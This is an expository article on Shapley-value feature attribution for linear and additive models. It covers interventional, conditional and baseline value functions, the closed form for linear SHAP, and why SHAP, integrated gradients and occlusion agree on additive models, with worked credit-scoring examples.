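# Shapley values for linear and additive models under feature independence and dependence

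## Shapley values and the ways of leaving a feature out

Shapley values divide a model's prediction among its input features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s, in cooperative game theory, to decide how several players should split a sum they earn together. Machine-learning researchers later replaced the players with features and the earnings with the prediction. A feature's share of a given prediction is its attribution. A lender might use attributions to find out why its model gave an applicant a low score.

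Shapley values depend on what the model would have predicted without a given feature, and the model itself does not define that prediction. Researchers have proposed several ways to define it, which can lead to different attributions even for the simplest models in common use, which only add up weighted inputs.

### Linear and additive models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant:

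f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

A lender might score applicants as 500 + 2 × income − 40 × missed payments, with income in thousands of dollars a year. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has missed one payment scores 500 + 100 − 40 = 560. Another missed payment would lower any applicant's score by 40 points.

An additive model lets each feature act through a curve of its own:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

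The lender might stop counting income above 80, making the income term 2 × min(income, 80). The score would no longer be linear, but it would still be additive, as every linear model is, because the effect of income does not depend on missed payments. Suppose instead that the lender takes off only 20 points per missed payment from people who earn more than 80. The effect of a missed payment then depends on income. This is an interaction, and no sum of single-feature functions can reproduce it.

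Even here, how much of the 560 we attribute to income depends on the reference we choose. The applicant's income adds 100 points compared with someone who earns nothing, but lowers the score by 20 points compared with an average applicant, who earns 60.

### The Shapley value of a game

A cooperative game consists of n players and a function v that gives every group S of players a worth, v(S). Suppose Ana and Ben are freelancers. Ana would earn 10 alone, Ben would earn 20 alone, and together they would earn 50. An empty group earns nothing. If Ana starts and Ben joins her, Ana adds 10 and Ben adds 40. If Ben starts, he adds 20 and Ana adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives Ana 20 and Ben 30.

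The amount that player i adds on joining a group, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is i's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of i's marginal contributions over all n! orders in which the players can arrive. Each contribution depends on who came before i but not on the sequence in which they came, so the same average is also a weighted sum over groups:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all groups S without i

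Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that the weights come from counting the orders in which players can arrive. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, then i arrives, and the rest can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. For Ana and Ben, both weights are 1/2. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, write out the three-player game. A player's contribution has weight 1/3 when neither or both of the others are already there, and 1/6 in each case where only one of them is. The number of terms in the sum grows quickly, since twenty players can form more than a million groups.

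Shapley's rule has four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all players and ∅ the empty group. In any single order the contributions telescope to this total, so their averages add up to it as well.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them get the same value.
- Linearity: a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's values in each, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the values by it.
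- The dummy property: a player who never changes v, so that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, gets zero.

No other rule has all four. For any group T, there is a game that assigns 1 to every group containing all of T and 0 to every other group. Players outside T never change the total, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they must share the 1 equally. Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity fixes all the values. Ana and Ben's game is 10 times the game for Ana alone, plus 20 times the game for Ben alone, plus 20 times the game for the pair. That gives Ana 10 + 10 and Ben 20 + 10, as before.

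The argument also holds when the payoff is a list of numbers. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, proved that for a model with several outputs, the four properties require a separate Shapley calculation for each output. We can therefore treat f as a function with a single output without loss of generality.

### Three ways to fill the gap

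The uniqueness theorem takes v as given. That is reasonable for two freelancers, since one can at least imagine asking what each would earn alone. For a model, only the worth of the full group, the prediction f(x), is obvious. The lender's formula needs both an income and a count of missed payments, so it can't return a score for an income alone. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, most models share this limitation.

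One remedy is to train a new model for every subset of features, but the attributions then describe all of these models, not only the one in use. The more common remedy is to keep the original model and fill in the missing inputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and classifies them by how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the effects. The Shapley formula determines only how the effects are summarised. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls the uniqueness result meaningless when several choices of v are available. This is slightly overstated, since the theorem still holds for each v separately, but the theorem doesn't help in choosing between them.

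Three choices of v matter most. To illustrate them, let f = 3x₁ + x₂ and let the input be (1, 2). Across the data, the two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.5. In the formulas, x_S stands for the known features at their actual values, and "rest" stands for the features left out.

The baseline value function borrows the missing values from one reference input x′, the baseline:

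v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

With the baseline (0, 0), knowing only the first feature gives v({1}) = 3 × 1 + 0 = 3. Shapley values computed from this v are called baseline Shapley values, and they depend explicitly on the baseline x′.

Where no single reference stands out, one can average over many. The interventional value function draws the left-out features from the data without regard to the known ones:

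v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here E is the average over the draws of X_rest. In the example X₂ averages 0, so v({1}) is again 3. Because the Shapley value is linear in v, interventional Shapley values equal the baseline Shapley values averaged over baselines drawn from the data. The name "interventional" comes from causal inference. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) writes the same quantity as E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" means setting the features in S to their values rather than observing them there. Other authors call this version marginal.

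The draws preserve any dependence among the left-out features. An older variant draws every feature separately, and Sundararajan and Najmi give an example where this matters. If x₁ and x₂ are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, the product x₁x₂ averages 0.5 in the data but 0.25 under separate draws. For an additive model the two procedures agree, because the average of a sum depends only on each feature's own distribution.

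The conditional value function uses what the known features reveal about the missing ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

This is a conditional expectation, the average prediction among inputs whose known features have the given values. Among guesses at f(x) based only on those features, it has the smallest expected squared error. Some authors call this version observational.

Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two features follow a straight line when plotted against each other. In the example, inputs with x₁ = 1 have x₂ = 0.5 on average, so the conditional v({1}) is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. The other two value functions gave 3 for the same model and input.

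Two features X₁ and X₂ are independent when X₂ has the same distribution at every value of X₁. If all the features are mutually independent, drawing the missing ones with or without regard to the known ones gives the same distribution, so the interventional and conditional functions coincide for every model. For a given model, they can also coincide when features are dependent. Sarpong and Commey's statement that the functions agree only under mutual independence is therefore right about all models at once but too strong for a given model. For example, let X₁ be normal with mean zero, and let X₂ equal X₁ or −X₁ on the toss of a fair coin. The features are dependent, but each has mean zero whatever the other's value, so the two versions of v(S) agree for every linear model.

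Efficiency holds for all three choices, but the reference value differs. The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′) under the baseline version and to f(x) − E[f(X)] under the other two.

### Two meanings of "dummy"

In Shapley's theorem, a dummy is a player who never changes v. In much of the writing on attribution, a dummy is a feature that never changes the output of the model function f when the other features are held fixed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires zero attribution for such a feature and calls this requirement Sensitivity(b). Sundararajan and Najmi call it Dummy. Here, "the dummy axiom" means this requirement about f, and "the dummy property" means the corresponding requirement about v.

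Under the baseline and interventional functions, the dummy axiom follows from the dummy property. If f ignores a feature, adding that feature to S only changes its value inside f, so v stays the same. This does not follow under the conditional function, where adding an ignored feature can change v because it can carry information about a feature that f uses.

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which conditional Shapley values credit a feature the model ignores. The model is f = y², with x as a second, unused feature. Nearly all the data sit at (x, y) = (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal parts, and a vanishingly small share sits at (5, 5), the input to explain. The average prediction is about 2.5 and the prediction at (5, 5) is 25. Only that point has x = 5 or y = 5, so knowing either value determines the other, and v({x}) and v({y}) are both 25. The two features therefore split the difference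 of 22.5 equally, and x gets 11.25. This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, because x does change v. The interventional and conditional camps disagree mainly about whether the result is a defect or a legitimate measure of the information in x.

Only the interventional version of Shapley values guarantees zero attribution for features that f ignores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) introduces both the observational and the interventional versions but lists this guarantee as a property of Shapley values in general.

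Linearity, by contrast, holds for all three value functions, because each is linear in f. Sundararajan and Najmi report a failure for conditional values when they add the model x to the model y², but their example treats each model as a game with one player and the sum as a game with two. When both features are players in all three games, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to the 13.25 it gets from the sum.

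### Integrated gradients and occlusion

Two other attribution methods also start from a baseline x′. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed for neural networks, moves all the features together along the straight line from x′ to x. On the way it records the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when feature i alone moves:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

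The integral is the average of that rate along the line. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Occlusion is cruder. It puts one feature back to its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and takes the drop in output:

Occᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

In game-theoretic terms, the drop in output from removing feature i alone is that feature's marginal contribution when it joins last. These drops need not sum to f(x) − f(x′).

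With an interaction the methods can all disagree. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), an example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan. The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line x₁ is always the smaller feature, so integrated gradients gives it the whole 1 and gives x₂ nothing. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2, since neither raises the minimum without the other. Occlusion gives each feature 1, for a total of 2, because resetting either one brings the output back to zero. (Sundararajan and Najmi repeat the example with the input (5, 1) and print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 1/2 each there too.)

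### What SHAP computes

Lundberg and Lee gave this family of methods its usual name, SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation of the model's output given the known features. Since that is hard to compute, they offered two optional simplifications. If the features are assumed independent, the conditional value function becomes the interventional one. If the model is assumed linear as well, the left-out features can be replaced by their means, which gives the baseline function with the average input as x′. Each attribution is then the feature's weight times its deviation from its mean.

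Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in the same paper, assumes that features are independent. As Aas and colleagues explain, it takes values for the left-out features from rows of the training data, chosen without regard to the known features. On correlated data it therefore estimates interventional Shapley values, although it starts from a conditional definition. Covert and colleagues list SHAP under both kinds of removal, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone which quantity a paper reports.

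## The Shapley value of a feature in a linear model

For a linear model, the interventional Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the distance of its value from the mean:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

The formula does not include the other features' weights or values, or any correlation. Computing each attribution takes one subtraction and one multiplication, with no sum over groups of features.

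### The derivation

The interventional v(S) averages the output over draws of the left-out features. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms are correlated, so

v(S) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ (over j in S) + Σ wⱼE[Xⱼ] (over j not in S)

When feature i joins S, wᵢxᵢ replaces wᵢE[Xᵢ] and every other term stays as it was:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = wᵢxᵢ − wᵢE[Xᵢ] = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

The right-hand side does not depend on S, so feature i makes the same marginal contribution to every group. The Shapley value averages these contributions with weights that sum to one, and therefore equals their common value.

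The weights sum to 1. There are (n − 1)! / [s! (n − 1 − s)!] groups of size s that leave out feature i, and each has weight s! (n − s − 1)! / n!, so the groups of each size have a total weight of 1/n. There are n possible sizes, from 0 to n − 1. In a random order of the features, feature i is equally likely to arrive in any of the n positions.

In the example f = 3x₁ + x₂, both features have mean 0, their correlation is 0.5, and the input is (1, 2). The interventional function does not depend on the correlation, and its values are v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 3, v({2}) = 2 and v({1, 2}) = 5. Feature 1 adds 3 if it joins first and 5 − 2 = 3 if it joins last. Feature 2 adds 2 either way. The attributions 3 and 2 sum to 5, which is the prediction minus the average prediction of 0.

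The same argument works for any additive model, with gᵢ(xᵢ) in place of wᵢxᵢ. For logistic regression, it applies to the log-odds but not to the probability.

### Where independence comes in

Aas and colleagues prove the same formula in an appendix, but they start from the conditional value function. There the missing features take their average values given the known ones:

v(S) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ (over j in S) + Σ wⱼE[Xⱼ | X_S = x_S] (over j not in S)

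Because the model is linear, the average splits into these separate terms. Independence then lets us replace each conditional mean E[Xⱼ | X_S = x_S] with the ordinary mean E[Xⱼ], and the rest of the proof is the same as above. The argument uses independence only in this step. The interventional function contains ordinary means from the start, so the formula holds for interventional Shapley values under any dependence, even if one feature is an exact copy of another.

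The conditional version needs a further condition, but one weaker than full independence is enough. It suffices that knowing some features never changes the mean of the others, as with the coin-toss features X₁ and ±X₁ described earlier. The recurring example fails this condition, so its conditional contribution of feature 1 depends on when the feature joins.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) treat the two cases separately. They note that Aas and colleagues had shown the formula for independent features, and that the interventional function gives the same attributions. They also sampled groups of features to estimate conditional Shapley values for the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with normal features of mean zero. When the features were independent, the estimates were 1, 2 and 3 in every run. This matches the derivation, in which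 every sampled group yields the same contribution. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also gives the interventional formula without requiring independence, and interprets it as the change in output from setting the feature to its average.

Other papers blur the distinction between the conditional and interventional value functions. Biccari and colleagues define v(S) by a conditional expectation, but then describe the remaining features as varying "according to their background distribution", which describes the interventional function. Lundberg and Lee state the formula for independent features only, which is correct given their conditional definition of SHAP. On correlated data, the formula only approximates the conditional Shapley value but still gives the interventional one exactly, which readers of their paper may miss.

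### From situational importance to Linear SHAP

The quantity wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) was in use before anyone applied Shapley values to machine-learning models. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) call it the "situational importance" of a feature's value, citing Christopher Achen's 1982 book on regression. They describe it as the difference between a feature's contribution at its actual value and its expected contribution.

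Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) had already published a game-theoretic method for explaining classifiers in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, using sampling to avoid the exponential running time of an exact calculation. In the later paper, they started from situational importance and looked for a way to generalise it to models with interactions.

In an additive model, a feature's situational importance is exactly the prediction minus the average output when only that feature is varied. This method can fail when features interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two binary features is 1, and that both are 1. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both get zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that a general method has to vary every subset of features, and their way of dividing the resulting interactions among the features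 turned out to be the Shapley value. In this example, if each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, the average output is 3/4 and each feature's Shapley value is 1/8.

They too defined the value of a subset as a conditional expectation and then restricted the calculation to independent features. Lundberg and Lee did the same in 2017, named the formula Linear SHAP, and credited Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noting it earlier.

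In their formula, Lundberg and Lee mistakenly give the reference output, φ₀, as the constant b. By efficiency, φ₀ must equal the average prediction, b + Σ wⱼE[Xⱼ], as Aas and colleagues state. The two values are equal only when the weighted means sum to zero, as in the recurring example.

They do not agree for the lender's model, 500 + 2 × income − 40 × missed payments. Suppose applicants earn 60 and have missed 0.5 payments on average, so the average score is 500 + 120 − 20 = 600. For the applicant who earns 50 and has missed one payment, the Shapley values are 2 × (50 − 60) = −20 for income and −40 × (1 − 0.5) = −20 for missed payments. Adding these to 600 gives the applicant's actual score of 560, while adding them to b = 500 would give 460.

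### Reading the attributions

A feature can have an attribution of zero even when the model uses it. In the recurring example, feature 1 has three times the weight of feature 2, but its attribution at the input (0, 2) is zero because its value equals its mean. A feature whose value is zero can also have a sizeable attribution. For example, an applicant with no missed payments gets −40 × (0 − 0.5) = +20 for that feature.

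Attributions can also cancel. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, where both features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/3, the attributions are 1 and −1, and the prediction is 4, the same as the average. Someone who looked only at the prediction might think this input is typical.

A feature's Shapley value does not depend on its units. If the lender records income in dollars instead of thousands, the weight falls from 2 to 0.002 and the deviation grows from −10 to −10,000, so the product is still −20. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit both rescales the feature and moves its zero point. Moving the zero point shifts the value and the mean equally, so it does not affect their difference. It does change the raw product wᵢxᵢ, which is a good reason to subtract the mean.

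SHAP's tutorial notebook *Explaining a model that uses standardized features* uses this invariance. It standardises each feature in Californian housing data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then fits a linear regression. It plots the resulting attributions against the original feature values without recalculating them. According to the notebook, this does not work for principal component analysis, which replaces the features with weighted mixtures of them, so the attributions belong to the mixtures.

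To rank features across a whole dataset, one cannot simply average their attributions, because deviations from the mean average to zero. Averaging the absolute values gives

|wᵢ| × E|Xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]|

A standard normal feature lies about 0.80 from its mean on average, so the global scores in the recurring example are about 2.39 and 0.80. When features are standardised, Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the weight as a measure of global importance. This gives the same ranking as the global scores if the features' distributions have the same shape, but not in general. A yes/no feature that is "yes" for 1% of inputs lies on average only 0.2 standard deviations from its mean. With the same standardised weight as a normal feature, it gets a quarter of the normal feature's global score, even though its attribution is very large for the few "yes" inputs.

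### The choice of background

The means are taken over a set of inputs, usually called the background, and changing the background changes the attributions. Suppose we compare the input (1, 2) with a subgroup whose means are (2, 0) instead of (0, 0). Feature 1's attribution changes from 3 to 3 × (1 − 2) = −3, so it now lowers the prediction instead of raising it, even though the model and the input are the same. Feature 2 still gets 2. The attributions sum to −1, which is the prediction of 5 minus the subgroup's average prediction of 6.

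A linear model's attributions depend on the background only through the feature means, so two backgrounds with equal means give identical attributions even if they differ in spread or correlation. Changing the background shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount for every input, so the difference between two inputs' attributions for that feature stays the same. For example, an applicant who earns 70 gets 40 points more for income than one who earns 50, whatever the background. However, changing the background can change the sign of an attribution and the ranking of features for a single input.

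If the background is a random sample of m rows, its mean has sampling error, and so does the attribution. The attribution's standard error is |wᵢ|σᵢ/√m, where σᵢ is the feature's standard deviation. For feature 1 in the recurring example, a sample of 100 rows gives a standard error of 3 × 1/10 = 0.3, a tenth of the attribution.

### What LinearExplainer computes

In the Python library shap, the LinearExplainer class for linear models takes a model and a "masker", an object that determines how to fill in missing features. According to SHAP's documentation, the Independent masker gives interventional values and the Impute masker gives conditional ones. An older option, feature_perturbation, offered the same choice by name, but it is now deprecated and defaults to None.

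If the user passes an ordinary table of background data, the closed form gives interventional values. The documentation says of this case that "Assuming features are independent leads to interventional SHAP values", which repeats the confusion about independence. It later says, more accurately, that the interventional approach breaks the dependence between features.

The mean in the formula may differ from the mean of the full table because SHAP's Independent masker, by default, uses at most 100 background rows and subsamples any larger table. In the programmers' forum thread *SHAP values for linear model different from those calculated manually*, a user applied the formula by hand to a house-price model, using the means of the full training set. For the age of the houses in an area, the user got −0.460, while LinearExplainer returned −0.472. A reply traced the difference to the masker's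 subsample. The weight and the two results imply that the mean age, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.542 in the full training set and about 0.555 in the subsample.

Checking that the attributions add up will not reveal the problem, because LinearExplainer measures them against the average prediction for the background rows it has drawn. Efficiency therefore holds exactly for any draw. The reply suggested passing fewer than 100 rows, which makes the two calculations agree but does not improve the estimate of the mean. Raising the masker's max_samples setting to the number of rows in the table makes the calculations agree and uses every row to estimate the mean. The documentation warns that larger backgrounds take longer to run, but for interventional values of a linear model the extra rows are used only to compute the mean.

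## Why SHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion agree on additive models

On an additive model, baseline Shapley values, integrated gradients and occlusion all give the same attributions, as long as they share a baseline x′. Each feature gets the change in its own term:

φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ)

For a linear model this is the feature's weight times its deviation from the baseline.

### The proof

For an additive model f(x) = c + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ), occluding feature i replaces xᵢ with its baseline value x′ᵢ. Only the i-th term changes, so the output drops by gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ).

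As in linear models, feature i adds gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ) to whichever group it joins, so its baseline Shapley value, the average of these contributions, is the same amount. Occlusion measures only the contribution of a feature that joins last, which here equals the Shapley value.

For integrated gradients, write hᵢ for the derivative of gᵢ. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is hᵢ(xᵢ), whatever values the other features take, so

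IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ hᵢ(x′ᵢ + α(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)) dα = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ)

by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Suppose the lender uses the capped income term, 2 × min(income, 80), and compares an applicant who earns 100 with a baseline applicant who earns 60. The term rises from 120 to 160, so baseline Shapley and occlusion both give income 40 points. The slope is 2 between 60 and 80 and 0 between 80 and 100, so its average is 1, and integrated gradients also gives 40 × 1 = 40 points. The slope at the applicant's income is 0, so a method that used only that slope would give income 0 points.

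The three methods still agree despite the kink at 80, but a jump would make them disagree. Suppose the lender adds 30 points for anyone who earns at least 50. The slope of this bonus is zero on both sides of the jump, so if the baseline income is below 50 and the applicant's is above it, integrated gradients gives the bonus 0 points, while SHAP and occlusion give it 30. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), this cannot happen if f has continuous derivatives everywhere, or if its steepness has an upper limit and it has a derivative at almost every point on the line from baseline to input.

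A decision tree's output changes only in jumps. For this reason, *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) recommends baseline Shapley as the more widely applicable method for tabular data. It notes that one attempt to extend integrated gradients to functions with jumps uses baseline Shapley at the jumps.

### Why the agreement extends to other methods

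Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both measure how much the output changes as feature i moves along paths from x′ to x. Baseline Shapley averages over the paths that switch one feature at a time, and integrated gradients uses the straight line. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two by splitting each feature's change into many small steps and treating every step as a player. As the steps shrink, the Shapley values of this larger game approach integrated gradients, provided f is smooth. In an additive model, a step in feature i changes the output by the same amount whatever the values of the other features, so every path gives the same total for feature i.

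A second argument, which does not use paths, starts with a model that uses only one feature, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) do in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. The dummy axiom gives every other feature zero, so efficiency assigns the whole change, gⱼ(xⱼ) − gⱼ(x′ⱼ), to feature j. An additive model is a sum of such one-feature models and a constant, so any method that satisfies both axioms and is linear in f must give the same attributions.

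Occlusion is not efficient in general, but it is efficient for one-feature models, the only case where the argument uses efficiency. Taimeskhanov and Garreau see the result as a sign that the axioms are too restrictive, since they leave no choice of attribution on simple models. For additive models this seems more like a strength, because it is hard to think of a good reason to give a feature anything other than the change in its own term.

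### Matching the references

The proof assumes one baseline. If we instead draw many baselines from a background sample and average the attributions, each method gives

gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)]

This is the interventional Shapley value and, as with linear models, it holds under any dependence between features.

GradientSHAP, a common variant of integrated gradients, estimates the average of integrated gradients over multiple baselines. Sarpong and Commey describe it as an estimator of the expected Shapley value, which is correct for additive models with smooth terms. When features interact, this average can differ from the expected Shapley value.

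Averaging over baselines and using the average baseline can give different attributions. For g(x) = x², with X standard normal and x = 2, all three methods give 4 − 0 = 4 when the baseline is the mean, 0. The interventional value is 4 − E[X²] = 4 − 1 = 3. The gap is 1 at every input, so at x = 0.5 the mean baseline gives 0.25 and the interventional value is −0.75.

The two references agree when g(E[X]) = E[g(X)]. Linear terms satisfy this for every distribution, and no other terms do. A curved term can satisfy it for a particular distribution, as x³ does when X is symmetric around zero. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, make the same point about neural networks. An earlier version of their method compared each input with a single average baseline. They call this incorrect for non-linear models and average over many baselines instead.

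With a single baseline, SHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion all give zero attribution to a feature that equals its baseline value, even in a model with interactions, so the choice of baseline can matter a lot. When Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained an image classifier using an all-black image as the baseline, dark pixels got little attribution, although some were visibly part of the object. Dark pixels got a much larger share when the baselines were 1,000 random training images.

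Gradient times input, another popular method, multiplies each feature's value by the slope at the input. For x² at x = 2 it gives 2 × 4 = 8, which matches neither 4 nor 3. It implicitly uses a baseline of zero and assumes that the slope is constant between that baseline and the input. The slope of a linear model is constant, so the method gives wᵢxᵢ, the same as the other three methods with a zero baseline.

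Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between a slope and an attribution with a linear model of capital after ten years, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar in the second investment returns almost ten times as much as one in the first. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the $10,000 as $1,000.) An investor can use the slopes to decide where to put the next dollar and the attributions to see where the existing capital came from.

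### Log-odds and probabilities

A model can be additive on one output scale and not on another. Logistic regression adds up the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then converts the total into a probability p. Let the log-odds be x₁ + x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1). The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.982. Suppose also that a lender approves an application when this probability is at least 0.9, and record approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The attributions to the two features are:

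| Method | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | (3, 1) | (0.352, 0.130) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 1) | (0.362, 0.121) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | (3, 1) | (0.251, 0.029) | (1, 0) |

When the output is the probability, the methods disagree because the curve flattens near 1. Feature 2 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.731 if it is added first, but only from 0.953 to 0.982 if it is added last. Baseline Shapley averages these gains of 0.231 and 0.029, while occlusion uses only the second. The occlusion values add up to 0.280, less than the total rise of 0.482. The output depends only on x₁ + x₂, so both partial derivatives are equal at every point and integrated gradients divides the total in the ratio 3 : 1. When the output is the decision, integrated gradients assigns zero to both features, because the output is flat except at the jump.

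*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compares Shapley values on these three scales for logit models and for probit models, which use the normal curve in place of the logistic one. On the additive scale, a feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature's deviation from its mean. On the probability scale, it also depends on the other features' values and variances. Kumar and Chandran find inputs where the sign of an attribution, or the top-ranked feature, changes with the scale.

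Suppose a probit model has intercept 1, two weights of 1, and independent normal features with mean 0 and standard deviations 2 and 1. For an input with both features at their means, the attributions are zero on the additive scale but about 0.135 and 0.048 on the probability scale. The probability attributions are not zero because they must sum to the difference between the predicted probability at this input, 0.841, and the average prediction, 0.658.

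*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining log-odds whenever possible, because probabilities are not additive. This removes the disagreement between methods, but an explanation of the log-odds does not directly explain the probability or the yes-or-no decision. Kumar and Chandran point out that a bank may use the probability to estimate its default rate and the decision to handle an application.

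Even on the log-odds scale, the order of operations matters when we average over a background. Suppose the log-odds are 0 for half of the background inputs and 4 for the other half. The average log-odds is 2, but the average probability is 0.741, which converts back to log-odds of only 1.05. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the two procedures define different games, which generally have different Shapley values. The formula gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)] applies to the game that averages log-odds. With a single baseline, the two procedures agree because there is nothing to average.

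*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) uses the additive structure of another classifier, naive Bayes, which adds up one log-odds contribution per feature. For two classes, a feature's Shapley value is this contribution minus an amount that is the same for everyone. These amounts cancel when we compare two people feature by feature, so the distance between them is the same whether we use Shapley values or the original contributions.

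### How each method divides an interaction

When features interact, the three methods divide the interaction differently. The pure interaction between two features is their joint effect minus their individual effects, v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). For a larger group, it is what remains after subtracting the effects of all smaller groups within it. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik et al., 2025) shows that the Shapley value splits each pure interaction equally among the features involved, whereas occlusion gives each of them the whole amount. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline instead divides a product such as x₁²x₂ in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets two thirds and x₂ one third.

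Sundararajan and Najmi's example (x₁ + x₂)³, with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), shows all three rules at work. Multiplying out the cube gives four terms, and each method credits x₁ and x₂ as follows:

| Term | Value | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁³ | 125 | (125, 0) | (125, 0) | (125, 0) |
| 3x₁²x₂ | 75 | (37.5, 37.5) | (50, 25) | (75, 75) |
| 3x₁x₂² | 15 | (7.5, 7.5) | (5, 10) | (15, 15) |
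| x₂³ | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Total | 216 | (170, 46) | (180, 36) | (215, 91) |

The methods agree on the additive part, x₁³ + x₂³, and disagree only on the two mixed terms. Occlusion counts the mixed terms twice, so its attributions sum to 306 instead of 216.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) also traces the difference between integrated gradients and Shapley values to the interaction terms. It suggests integrated gradients for cases where a player who puts in more deserves a larger return. In the cube example, the integrated gradients totals are in the ratio 5 : 1, the same as the inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property proportionality, which means that the attributions are proportional to the feature values if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero.

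Baseline Shapley instead satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if f never decreases when a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. Integrated gradients can violate this. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients attributed the whole output of 1 to x₁. If x₁ rises to 4, the output rises to 3, but x₂ is now the smaller feature and receives the whole attribution, so the attribution of x₁ falls from 1 to 0. Under baseline Shapley, it rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

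Sundararajan and Najmi consider attribution methods that satisfy linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom, indifference to units and some technical conditions. They prove that baseline Shapley is the only such method that also satisfies demand monotonicity, and that integrated gradients is the only one that also satisfies proportionality. Users have to choose between these two properties only for models with interactions. On smooth additive models, the two methods reduce to the same formula, which satisfies both properties.

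Splitting interactions equally can also produce attributions that give little information about individual features. Suppose a model multiplies d independent features, each with mean zero. If any feature is left out, the average output is zero, so every feature gets f(x)/d regardless of its own value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues from such cases that Shapley values suit additive models but are conceptually limited for others, even when the features are independent.

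### Whether agreement implies additivity

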